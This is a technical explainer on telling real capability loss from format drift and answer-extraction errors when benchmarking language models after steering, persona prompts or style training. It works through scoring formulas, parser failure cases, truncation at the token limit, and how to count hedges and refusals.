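# Telling capability loss from format drift after steering and persona interventions

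## What behavioral interventions change and how benchmarks score the result

A behavioral intervention is a change meant to alter how a language model behaves, not what it can do. For example, a company may make its assistant sound warmer, a user may tell a chatbot to reply as a cardiologist, or a researcher may adjust a model's internal state to see whether it flatters people less. People usually check whether the change has harmed anything else by comparing the altered and original models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the altered model often scores lower.

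Steering and persona interventions tend to cause format drift, a change in the length, wording, hedging or layout of the answers. A short program usually scores the benchmark by searching for the final answer in an expected place. A score can therefore fall because the model no longer solves the problems, because the program misses correct answers, or because the new way of answering interferes with the reasoning. The remedy depends on the cause, since a scoring script is easy to repair, but a model that has stopped solving problems may need a different intervention.

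Most of the direct evidence comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. How far it applies to the largest current systems is uncertain.

### Activation steering

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, which each layer of the model revises before the model predicts the next token. These numbers are called activations, and the list passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Activation steering adds a vector, another list of the same length, to the activations while the model runs. It does not change the weights, which are the parameters learned in training.

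The vector usually comes from a contrast. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the model pairs of prompts containing the same two-option question. One prompt ended with the letter of the option that displays a behavior, the other with the letter of the opposite option. They recorded the activations at that letter, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over all pairs. For N pairs, with h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations of the two prompts at layer ℓ, the steering vector is

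$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell}-h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

and the intervention replaces the activation at each steered token position t by

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, v_\ell .$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes against the behavior. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels much of what is specific to any single question. An earlier method, Activation Addition, took the difference from only one pair. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When a user proposed eating nothing but dessert, the model called it a great idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2.

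The same α can be a stronger or weaker intervention depending on the layer and model, because the typical length of the activations varies. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied the method to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and therefore reported the length of the added vector relative to that typical length. Within one model, increasing the strength generally increases both the behavior and the damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two Gemma-2 models across methods with an adjustable strength, although some weak interventions slightly improved scores they were not aimed at.

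Much of the side effect of steering is a change in how the model talks. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters toward one behavior at a time and had another model rate every output on 67 behaviors. Each steered behavior shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. About 64% of the variance in these effects lay along a single range from elaboration (more initiative, explanation and scaffolding) to terseness (more concise replies). On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness also made the model disclose more uncertainty. Random vectors moved the ratings by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, against 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant effect, so the drift depends on the vector's direction and is not just the result of perturbing the model. These are ratings of behavior, not benchmark scores,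 but they show that steering one trait is likely to change the length and shape of answers too.

### Persona prompts and style training

A persona prompt assigns the model a role in words. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) collected typical wordings in *Persona Non Grata*. The shortest was just the persona's name; others put "You are" before the persona, or told the model to adopt the identity and answer in strict accordance with its nature. The persona goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, and the benchmark question follows in a separate message with its own instructions. In *Persona Non Grata*, these were to give the option number in square brackets, either alone or in the last sentence after an explanation. The model has to follow both sets of instructions, but only those in the second message concern the scoring program.

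In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote real user requests with and without a role such as "as a data scientist", and attached the same checkable demands to both versions, such as exactly eight sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Adding the role lowered the share of responses that met all the demands by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4. The drop was largest for demands on the content within the response and smaller for demands on its outer structure. A request for a final line in a set form looks more like a demand on structure, so the result doesn't show that every persona breaks answer extraction at that rate.

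Style training changes the model's weights through fine-tuning, which continues its training on examples written in the desired style until that style becomes the default. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models fine-tuned for warmth with their originals and also tests a system prompt that asks for warmth. Results from fine-tuning are harder to interpret than those from the other two interventions because the training examples have subject matter as well as a tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that a drop in performance after warmth training may come from the shift in data rather than the warm tone, and that separating the two effects requires a control model trained on the same data without the warm rewriting.

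### From a question to a score

In an invented example, the question is how many packs of 12 pens a teacher must buy if she needs 150 pens. The benchmark prompt also includes an instruction to end the response with a line reading "Answer:" and a number. The answer in the key is 13.

The model first generates text. An unaltered model might write that 150 divided by 12 is 12.5, so she needs 13 packs, and end with "Answer: 13". The program then finds the final answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. Here the rule looks for "Answer:" and takes the number after it. The program compares this 13 with the 13 in the key and records a correct answer. If extraction returns nothing, the response is an unparsed answer, which benchmarks usually count as wrong.

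Real evaluations work the same way. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. The models reasoned step by step before choosing an option, and were steered with Auto Steer, a commercial tool that adjusts selected internal features. A response counted as correct only if it had a valid answer tag and the chosen option matched the key. With steering, the 8-billion-parameter model's recorded accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3%, but the total alone doesn't show how many misses were wrong choices and how many were responses without a valid tag.

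Some checks don't require a written answer. When Panickssery and colleagues tested steered models on MMLU, they converted the questions to two-option form and averaged the probability the model gave to the correct option. They found no significant harm. Because the model didn't write a response, this test could not detect problems that arise only during writing.

### Scoring artifact, recoverable loss and capability loss

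Suppose now that the steered model gets the pen question "wrong". Three different events could lie behind that entry.

The model may have written, "Thirteen packs will do nicely, with a few pens to spare!" The arithmetic is right, but the "Answer:" line is missing. This is a scoring artifact, a change in score that occurs because the program marks correct answers wrong or wrong answers right. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations instead of adding to them, reports a real case. On a small set of school arithmetic problems, the steered model often gave the correct answer but not in the expected format, and it scored much lower under a strict extraction rule than under a lenient one.

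The steered model may instead have written only "Answer: 12", which is wrong under any extraction rule. If the same model, still steered, is allowed to show its working, it writes 12.5, rounds up and gets 13, the correct answer. The terse style had made it skip the rounding step. This is called recoverable loss, where the answer itself is wrong but the model can get it right under the same intervention when allowed to answer in another form or at greater length.

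The third possibility is that the steered model answers, "150 divided by 12 is 14.5, so she needs 15 packs. Answer: 15". This is a capability loss if, while the intervention is active, the answer stays wrong under every reasonable way of asking, including with more room to respond, another layout and a plainer request. A single response can't establish this, because it takes a series of failed attempts at recovery, and someone has to judge which ways of asking are reasonable.

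The literature often uses "capability loss" more broadly. Raj, for instance, sets "capability-loss budgets" of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, which cap the fall in benchmark accuracy relative to the unsteered model. This measure is sensible for deciding whether to deploy a given setting, since a user who gets no usable answer is badly served whatever the cause. But it doesn't show which of the three cases occurred in the model.

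"Loss" is also an odd word for steering, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. Setting α to zero restores the original model. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the vector shifts the state at one layer and the remaining layers process the shifted state to predict the next token. Steering repeats this at successive tokens, and the model also reads its earlier output, so an error in the second line of a calculation becomes an input to the third. Capability loss under steering can therefore only mean that the steered model fails to reach an answer that the same weights reach without steering. A persona prompt also leaves the weights unchanged. Style training does change them, but a wrong answer afterward does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since another prompt may still bring it out.

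A well-formatted response can still contain faulty reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports failures in which a steered model writing multiple-choice questions kept the format but got the logic wrong. One question asks for the solution of cos(q) = 0.5 and offers 90, 180, 270 and 360 degrees, none of which is a solution. An extraction program would still parse a response like this easily.

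### Splitting the recorded score

A little algebra separates the scoring artifact from the other two. Let r be the share of responses from which the program extracts an answer, and a the accuracy among those. If unparsed answers count as wrong, then

$$\text{recorded accuracy} = r\,a .$$

Now let u be the accuracy among the unparsed answers, as a careful reader would judge it. A response that breaks off or never commits to an answer counts as wrong in u too. The share of all responses whose content is right is then

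$$\text{accuracy of content} = r\,a + (1-r)\,u .$$

The second term is the credit that the program failed to give. Neither formula accounts for wrongly extracted answers. If the steered model had written "13 packs, with 6 pens to spare", a rule that takes the last number would have extracted 6, and a correct response would have lowered a instead of r. The formulas also don't separate recoverable loss from capability loss, because both reduce the accuracy of content. The only way to tell them apart is to ask the model again.

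u varies a good deal between settings. Sprejer and colleagues observed that missing tags correlated strongly with incoherent text, which suggests a low u. In the arithmetic case from *Angular Steering*, many answers the strict rule rejected were correct, so u was considerable. A single default for u would have been misleading in at least one of these cases.

An invented benchmark of 1,000 questions shows how the quantities behave.

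| | Base model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers parsed | 980 | 800 |
| Right among the parsed | 700 | 560 |
| Share extracted, r | 98% | 80% |
| Accuracy among the parsed, a | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Recorded accuracy, r × a | 70% | 56% |

Recorded accuracy falls by 14 points, while accuracy among the parsed answers (a) falls by 1.4. Multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other attributes about 12.7 points of the drop to the fall in the parse rate (r) and about 1.3 to the fall in a. This split does not by itself show that steering damaged the format and left ability almost unchanged.

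The conclusion does not follow, because the two values of a describe different sets of questions. The base model's value covers 980 questions, while the steered model's covers only the 800 that yielded an answer, and those 800 may not be typical. Hard problems need long solutions, and a model that steering has made wordier may reach its length limit before the final line. Suppose the 200 unparsed questions are of this sort, and the base model got only 60 of them right. Its other 640 correct answers are then among the remaining 800 questions, of which the steered model got 560 right. The steered model therefore got 80 fewer answers right on the easier part of the test, and very little of that loss shows in the comparison of 71.4% with 70.0%.

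The selection can also run the other way. A chatty model may answer easy questions in a friendly sentence and keep to the required layout only when it has to calculate. Suppose the base model got 180 of the 200 unparsed questions right and 520 of the other 800. The steered model's 560 would then be an improvement of 40. Both cases produce the same table, so the two percentages in the fourth row are not enough to determine even the direction of the change. Bounds on u and a question-by-question significance test can narrow the possibilities.

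## How answer extraction marks correct answers as wrong

An extraction rule can lower the score by missing a correct answer, or raise it by crediting a response whose real answer is wrong. How often each error occurs depends on how the model formats its responses.

### Four common rules

Most scoring programs look for a required tag or phrase, a boxed answer, the last number in the text, or the first option letter. The table applies each rule to invented responses to the pen question, where the teacher needs 150 pens, sold in packs of 12, and the correct answer is 13 packs. For the option-letter rule, the choices are A) 12, B) 13, C) 14 and D) 15.

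| Rule | Correct answer that it misses | Wrong answer that it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Number after "Answer:" | "So 13 packs it is!" | "Answer: 13. On reflection, 12 packs will be enough." |
| Contents of the last box | "She needs 13 packs", with no box | 12 in a box, then "or, if she wants spares," and 13 in a box |
| Last number in the text | "Buy 13 packs. I'm 95% sure." | "12 packs will do, so don't pay for 13." |
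| First letter from A to D | "A lovely question! It's B." | "Buying 12 packs is enough, so A." |

Small additions to a response can make a tag rule like the one Sprejer and colleagues used miss a correct answer. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, marks the final answer with four hash signs. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) reports that a strict rule for this format rejects "#### $21" because of the dollar sign. XTuner, a library for training language models, searches only the last 300 characters of a response for a GSM8K answer, so it could miss a correctly marked answer followed by a long encouraging paragraph.

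Mathematics benchmarks often ask the model to put its answer in a box, using a typesetting command. The extraction program can find the right answer and still fail to match it to the key. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which Falcon-3 7B correctly solved a triangle problem whose answer is 45. The model wrote the required phrase "Final answer:" and then put 45 in a box. The rule found the phrase, but the extra markup prevented the match.

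The last-number rule needs no particular format and returns a number for almost every response, so the share of responses parsed, r, stays close to 100%. The rule's mistakes lower the accuracy among parsed answers, a. A researcher who tracks only the number of unparsed responses won't notice these mistakes.

Option letters also occur in ordinary words. In *SpatialViz-Bench*, a multiple-choice test of spatial reasoning about images, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) warn that a program can take "All" for option A or "Backward" for option B. In their benchmark, 310 questions offer the choice "All three other options are incorrect", usually as D, so a model that writes out this choice instead of its letter could be scored as answering A. Their remedy is to accept only letters that stand alone, but a program could still mistake the English article "A" for an option.

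Extraction programs often combine several patterns. For GSM8K, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a parser that tries a list of patterns in order and, if none match, takes a number near the end of the text. The report gives a strict score and a loose one that requires only a substring match, and it uses the loose score because Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one. Substring matching can also mark a wrong answer as correct, since 13 is a substring of 130.

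A more permissive extraction rule can give a lower score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of answers to the GSM8K test with Qwen3-8B and scored them with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, and requiring a number after the four hash signs gave 87.87%. The third rule looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, and used the last number only if it found none. It gave only 54.59%, because its patterns often matched a line in the middle of the calculation. A steered model that explains more of its arithmetic would produce more lines that such a rule could match by mistake.

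### Strict and flexible scoring of GSM8K

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, comes with two filters for GSM8K. The strict filter accepts a number only if it comes directly after the four hash signs or, in another version of the task, after "The answer is". The flexible filter takes the last number in the response. The harness applies both filters to the same outputs, so you can compare them without running the model again.

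In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), switching from the flexible to the strict answer-extraction filter changed the grades of 91 of 200 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The intervention under study was quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. The filter switch changed more than one and a half times as many grades as quantization did.

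For a behavioral intervention, however, it matters most whether the filter changes the difference between two models' scores. *zip2zip++* (2026) tests methods that let a model process text in fewer, larger tokens. Unmodified Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% under the strict filter and 75% under the flexible one. With the paper's own method, it scored 22% and 68%, so the modification appears to lower accuracy by 15 points under the strict filter but 7 under the flexible one. An older compression method scored 4% and 36%, which is a large loss under either filter, but the strict score alone would make the model look almost unable to do arithmetic.

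The flexible filter can be less accurate than the strict one. For a 14-billion-parameter model in the same paper, the last-number rule gave a score of 49%, compared with 66% under the strict rule, because a pattern in 275 of the 1,319 responses caused it to extract the wrong number. A combined rule, which takes the marked number if there is one and the last number otherwise, gave 70%.

Da and colleagues found that the two filters can disagree about the direction of a change. They studied a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some of its layers to save computation. Skipping layers lowered the score by 5.53 points under the flexible filter but raised it by 5.31 under the strict one. The unmodified model failed the strict format in 271 of 1,319 responses, compared with 121 for the modified model. The modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, which the unmodified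 model never did, and the flexible filter took 95 as the answer in 38 responses. A rule combining the two filters gave a change of −3.26 points, which is the most credible of the three figures because the rule avoids both faults they diagnosed. The rule can still fail when a model corrects itself after the answer marker, but in their checks the strict filter overrode a correct flexible reading in at most 0.61% of responses.

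*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a smaller example. It compares ways of compressing the intermediate results a model stores while it writes. One setting had an advantage over another under strict scoring, but under flexible scoring the two got 816 and 818 answers right, so the paper describes the advantage as sensitive to extraction.

These studies changed the models to make them more efficient, not to alter their behavior. They are still relevant to steering because the errors came from the layout of the answers, which steering and personas also change.

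### How often rules fail on unmodified models

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They ran 36 open-weight models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" and its answer, and allowed up to 2,048 tokens. They counted the responses from which their rule extracted no answer.

On multiple-choice questions, most models above a few billion parameters rarely gave an answer that could not be parsed. Phi-4 14B, for instance, had no more than 1% unparsed answers on any of the six multiple-choice benchmarks. But 98.7% of the much smaller EuroLLM 1.7B's answers were unparsed on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Unparsed answers were more common on open-ended mathematics problems. On three mathematics benchmarks, 6.7%, 25.4% and 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's answers were unparsed, although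 the instruction was the same. Some unparsed responses probably reached the length limit before the final line, particularly on hard problems.

The same data can be used to estimate u, the accuracy among unparsed answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report how many points each model lost to parsing failures, and u is that loss divided by the share of unparsed answers. The table shows these estimates for four models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

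| Model | Unparsed answers | Points lost to parsing | Accuracy among unparsed, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 68.2% | 1.7 | 2% |
| Llama-3 1B | 84.9% | 25.5 | 30% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18.5% | 2.4 | 13% |
| Llama-3 70B | 92.1% | 71.5 | 78% |

Even within the Llama-3 family, the rate of unparsed answers, u, ranges from 13% to 78% on the same benchmark with the same extraction rule. Most of the 70-billion-parameter model's unparsed answers were correct, while hardly any of the smallest model's were. A high rate is therefore a reason to read the unparsed answers, but researchers can't infer from it how many are correct.

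A low rate of unparsed answers does not guarantee accurate scores. Qwen-3 32B left only 0.1% of its answers unparsed on MMLU, yet the rule understated its accuracy by 27.9 points. Nearly all of that error arose when the program compared the extracted text with the answer key, so repairing only the unparsed answers would not have helped. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a better grader only for unparsed answers, agreement with their reference labels on multiple-choice questions rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. Using the same grader for every response raised agreement to 97.7%.

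The reference labels came from a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which was given the question, the answer key and the response. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a random sample and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time. That agreement is high enough to establish errors of 20 or 70 points, but differences of one or two points between systems could come from errors in the labels.

### Equivalence checkers, trained verifiers and language models as graders

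A grading program can use a symbolic equivalence checker to compare the extracted answer with the key, rather than requiring the text to match exactly. The checker converts both to mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, so 0.5 matches 1/2. This prevents many grading errors caused by differences in notation, but the checker only handles forms its developers anticipated.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the answers rejected by one such program, Prime Verifier, were correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and 226,000 of the responses contained a boxed answer that Prime Verifier marked wrong. Two language models then judged each of these responses again and agreed that about 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. This percentage is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the answers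 Prime Verifier checked.

To check the two judges, Xu and colleagues read 200 of the responses that both had accepted and found one mistake. This shows that few of the 87,000 are wrong, but not how many correct answers the judges missed. A language model also sorted the problems by the cause of the rejection, using seven broad classes and 31 finer ones. The most common cause was natural language in the response or the answer key, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces or different delimiters, and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. A style intervention that adds words to the final answer would lead to more rejections of the most common kind.

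Other extractors and verifiers are trained models. xFinder is a language model fine-tuned to extract the final answer from a response, and xVerify is fine-tuned to judge whether that answer is equivalent to the key. TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. BERT-as-a-Judge is a classifier with 210 million parameters that takes the question, the response and the key as input and outputs a probability that the response is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on about a million examples labeled by Nemotron.

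A general-purpose language model can also grade answers from a prompt, but a small one can do worse than the extraction rule. On GSM8K, the rule agreed with the Nemotron labels 94.4% of the time, compared with 98.8% for BERT-as-a-Judge, 99.0% for a prompted Qwen-3 14B and 71.2% for a prompted Qwen-3 0.6B. On MATH, agreement was 73.3% for the rule and close to 94% for both BERT-as-a-Judge and Qwen-3 14B. Letting the prompted models reason before grading did not make them more accurate.

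These rates measure agreement with another model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for estimating agreement with people. If a grader matches the model's labels with probability A and those labels match human labels with probability ρ, then

$$\text{agreement with people} = \rho A + (1-\rho)(1-A).$$

The second term counts cases in which the grader and the person agree because both disagree with the model's label. The formula assumes that the two kinds of disagreement are independent. On GSM8K, where ρ is 99.1%, it lowers the classifier's 98.8% to about 97.9%. On MATH, where ρ is 98.6%, the estimate is about 92.5%, so the grader would misjudge roughly one response in 13. The true figure could be higher or lower if people and graders tend to misjudge the same responses.

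Graders can also fill in a missing answer themselves, which extraction rules can't do. Suppose a steered model replies, "Just divide the pens by the pack size and round up, and you'll be all set!" The reply gives no answer, but a grader that can divide 150 by 12 may finish the calculation, match the result to the key and mark the response correct. The steered model's score then partly reflects the grader's ability, and the score rises most where the steered model is vague. A grader that can see the key may read the missing 13 into the response without calculating anything.

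One defense is to require the grader to quote the final answer and have a program confirm that the quotation occurs in the response. Another is to withhold the question, which gives the grader less opportunity to solve the problem itself. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their classifier on only the response and the key, its accuracy stayed at 93.9% on open mathematics problems and fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple-choice questions. Comparing the response with the key needs very little information from the question in these tasks. Accuracy fell more, by 5 points, where the answer was a passage from a text.

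### Why a failure rate from the base model does not carry over

Researchers sometimes validate a rule on the unmodified model and then apply it to the steered one. A formula that covers both kinds of extraction error shows what this assumes. Let c be the accuracy of content, m the share of correct answers that the rule misses, and f the share of wrong answers that it credits. Then

$$\text{recorded accuracy} = c\,(1-m) + (1-c)\,f .$$

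If m and f are the same for both models, the difference between their scores is (1 − m − f) times the difference in c. For example, with m at 5% and f at 1%, a true loss of 10 points appears as 9.4, so extraction errors at these rates would distort the comparison only slightly.

But m and f depend on how the model writes, which the intervention changes. Suppose c stays at 70%, f is zero, and a chattier style raises m from 2% to 20%. Recorded accuracy then falls from 68.6% to 56%, although the steered model gets as many problems right as before. Something like this happened in the arithmetic case from *Angular Steering*.

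The layer-skipping results show that testing a filter on the base model can be misleading. The flexible filter misread none of the base model's 1,319 responses but 2.9% of the modified model's, so a test on the base model would have missed the problem. The strict filter failed on 20.5% of the base model's responses but only 9.2% of the modified model's, so adjusting both scores by the base model's failure rate would have overcorrected the modified model's score.

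Trained graders can also misjudge answers when the format changes. The version of BERT-as-a-Judge trained on answers with a prescribed final line was 97.7% accurate on multiple-choice responses in that format and 94.0% accurate on free-form responses. A version trained on free-form responses was 97.6% accurate on them. Long responses containing several plausible answers accounted for 22% of the disagreements with human labels. A grader's error rate on concise answers may therefore underestimate its error rate on answers from a model that steering has made wordy.

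### Auditing the parser

The basic audit rescores saved outputs from both conditions using two or more extraction rules that fail for different reasons, such as the strict and flexible GSM8K filters. If the score drop changes substantially with the rule, part of the drop is a scoring artifact under at least one rule. The responses on which the rules disagree are the most useful to read first.

Hand-labelling is still necessary because two extraction rules can make the same mistake. The sample should include parsed and unparsed answers from both the base and the steered model. The labeller should write down the final answer the response gives, or "none", before looking at the key. Otherwise, they may fill in a missing answer, as a language-model grader would. Verma recommends including responses with intermediate numbers, several boxed expressions, units and malformed layouts.

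A modest sample of the unparsed answers can give a useful estimate of u. In the invented benchmark from the previous section, the steered model left 200 of 1,000 answers unparsed and had a recorded accuracy of 56%. If someone reads a random 100 of the unparsed answers and finds 40 correct, u is about 40%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points. The parser therefore missed about 80 correct answers, give or take 20, and the accuracy of content is about 64%, plus or minus 2 points, provided the parsed answers are scored correctly.

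Checking that last condition requires a separate sample. If 100 random parsed answers contain no scoring errors, the error rate among all parsed answers could still be as high as about 3%. For the 800 parsed answers in the example, that means up to 24 mistakes, or 2.4 points on the whole benchmark. An audit of this size is enough to explain a 14-point drop but too small to determine the cause of a 2-point drop.

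Sometimes an audit shows that parsing errors don't explain a drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that many open-weight models did worse on their 1,180 spatial problems when prompted to reason before answering. Longer responses are harder to parse, so they scored three of the models under two rules. One rule looked for phrases such as "the answer is" and took the letter from the text that followed. The other also required the letter to stand alone and tried more patterns if that search failed. The models' accuracy fell by 8.2, 5.2 and 8.5 points under the first rule and by 7.3, 5.0 and 9.7 under the second. Each model's drop differed by at most 1.2 points between the rules, and one drop was larger under the second.

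Wang and colleagues conclude that the drop is a reasoning failure, not a parsing error. The comparison makes a parsing error unlikely, since it would have to lower the score by nearly the same amount under both rules. It is still possible, because both rules begin with the same list of phrases and could fail to recognize the same correct answers. Reading a few dozen rejected responses from each condition would test for this directly.

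## Longer answers, hedging and refusals

Answer extraction can't succeed if the response contains no final answer. This can happen when a wordy model reaches the token limit before answering or a cautious model refuses to answer. When another language model grades the responses, even a clear, correct answer can lose marks for its length or tone.

### Answers cut off by the token limit

Evaluation programs set a maximum number of tokens per response. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how a limit copied from an older setup can be too low for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The response is cut off before the answer line and scores zero. A steering vector or persona that adds explanation and encouragement can cause the same problem in a non-reasoning model.

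A token limit can greatly reduce a model's score. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, on basic tasks such as adding and sorting lists of numbers. It scored 72.23% with an average of 6,066 tokens per response, but 53.48% when responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. The weights were the same in both runs, so the limit caused the 19-point drop.

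The easiest way to detect truncation is to save the stop reason, which shows whether the model ended its response or reached the length limit. Researchers should then report the share of responses that reached the limit separately for the base and steered models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives these rates for every model it tests, because a gap in accuracy may reflect only how often each condition produces an answer.

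If many responses stop at the token limit, the next step is to rerun them with a higher limit. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this for seven reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Of 15,385 runs with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 413 reached the limit. They reran those 413, plus three others without a valid answer, at twice the limit. Of the 408 reruns they kept, 341 gave a valid answer, though not necessarily a correct one.

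An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how much a rerun can change the comparison when the token limit rises from 1,024 to 4,096.

| | Base model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses at the first limit | 10 | 150 |
| Correct with the first limit | 700 | 610 |
| Further correct answers from the rerun | 4 | 88 |
| Correct in total | 704 | 698 |

The gap shrinks from 9 points to 0.6, so most of the drop was recoverable loss. If a response had already stated the right answer before it was cut off and was missing only the final line, the error would be a scoring artifact instead.

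Rerunning only the truncated responses slightly favors the model with more of them. If outputs are sampled at random, those questions get a second attempt, while questions with a complete but wrong answer do not. Wang, Xue and colleagues note that their mixed set of runs is not equivalent to running everything with the larger limit. Rerunning both models on all the questions gives a cleaner comparison between a base and a steered model.

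A larger limit doesn't help a model that stops too early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B left its reasoning unfinished in 78.9% of responses on GSM8K, although none reached the limit. Researchers therefore need to count missing answers as well as responses at the limit. They should also read some of the responses that reach it, because a model that keeps repeating one sentence will reach any limit.

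### Counting or excluding missing answers

Some evaluations exclude responses without a parsed answer instead of counting them as wrong. In the invented example, this would give the steered model an accuracy of 71.8% (610 of 850) and the base model 70.7% (700 of 990), turning a 9-point loss into a gain of about 1 point.

How a paper counts missing answers matters little when there are few of them. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), 185 of 8,640 responses were truncated. Accuracy was 83.46% counting these as wrong, 85.29% excluding them and 85.60% counting them as right. But missing answers can cluster in one part of a test. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), 3% to 25% of GPT-5's responses to binary addition problems were truncated, depending on the input format. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 0.58 on a 0-to-1 scale at some intermediate problem sizes. *Seeking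 in Space* (2026) marks any result with more than 15% of responses affected and leaves it out of its rankings.

Srivastava and colleagues also exclude unparsed answers, and they audited their parser to justify this. They checked a sample of 500 responses by hand, drawn from different tasks and model families. The parser looked for a boxed answer first, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then for code output, and finally for a number in the last lines. They report a success rate of 98.7% and sort the remaining 1.3% into three kinds of failure:

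- In 47% of failures, the model gave several contradictory answers.
- In 31%, the answer was buried in thousands of tokens without a clear marker.
- In 22%, the output had broken down, for example into endless repetition of a character.

A failure rate of 1.3% means only six or seven responses out of 500, which can't be divided to give these percentages. The breakdown may come from a larger set that the paper doesn't describe, so it is best read as a list of possible failures.

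The paper argues for excluding these failures because they are "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations". For the first and third kinds, that is a reason to count them. A model that contradicted itself or broke down failed the question, and leaving the question out raises its score. At a failure rate of 1.3%, the increase is less than one point for a model that scores 72%, but it could be much larger for a steered model that often rambles or repeats itself. The paper's pseudocode seems to include every response in the total, so it is unclear which rule produced the published scores.

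### A large change in length with a small loss

Length can change a lot without a large drop in accuracy. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, to write less. Such models often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait" to check a result they already have. Vitenko built the steering vector from 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to make such a check. At each point, a trained network converted the activation into a text description. Vitenko edited the description to predict that the solution would continue instead of being checked, and a second trained network converted both versions back into activations. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations, and VERS adds it at paragraph breaks in the reasoning.

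On the full GSM8K test, with four responses to each of 1,319 questions, steering cut the number of tokens by 45.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points from 90.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 1.42. The loss is probably real, but small relative to the reduction in length. A prompt for concise solutions cut tokens by 34.9% with no clear change in accuracy.

Harder problems gave a different result.

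| Test | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.8% | −0.82 points |
| MATH-500 | 31.3% | −3.05 points |
| Competition problems | 14.1% | −7.0 points |

Accuracy fell most where response length changed least. Within MATH-500, accuracy did not change on the easiest problems and fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. One likely reason is that hard problems need more of the checks that the steering removes, although Vitenko did not isolate this cause. Response length alone would not have predicted the drop in accuracy on any of these tests.

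Reversing the vector made the model write more. At a quarter of the main strength, responses to a set of mostly school arithmetic questions were 35% longer, and accuracy fell by 0.62 points, which is within the margin of error. At full strength, responses were more than three times as long, 55% of them reached the token limit, and accuracy fell by 5 points to about 49%. That accuracy is inconsistent with Vitenko's stated rule of counting every response at the limit as wrong, which would cap accuracy at about 45%. Some of these responses must have received credit, so it's hard to tell how much of the 5-point drop is due to truncation.

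### Hedges, multiple answers, abstentions and refusals

A complete response can still fail to give one definite answer. The table shows four ways this can happen with the pen question, where the correct answer is 13 packs, and how to score each.

| Type | Example | Score | Also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | "Probably 13 packs, but I could be wrong." | Correct | The hedge |
| Several answers | "It's 12 packs, or possibly 13." | Not correct | Whether one of them is right |
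| Abstention | "I'm not sure enough to give a number." | Not correct | That the model abstained |
| Refusal | "I can't help with purchases." | Not correct | That the model refused, and its reason |

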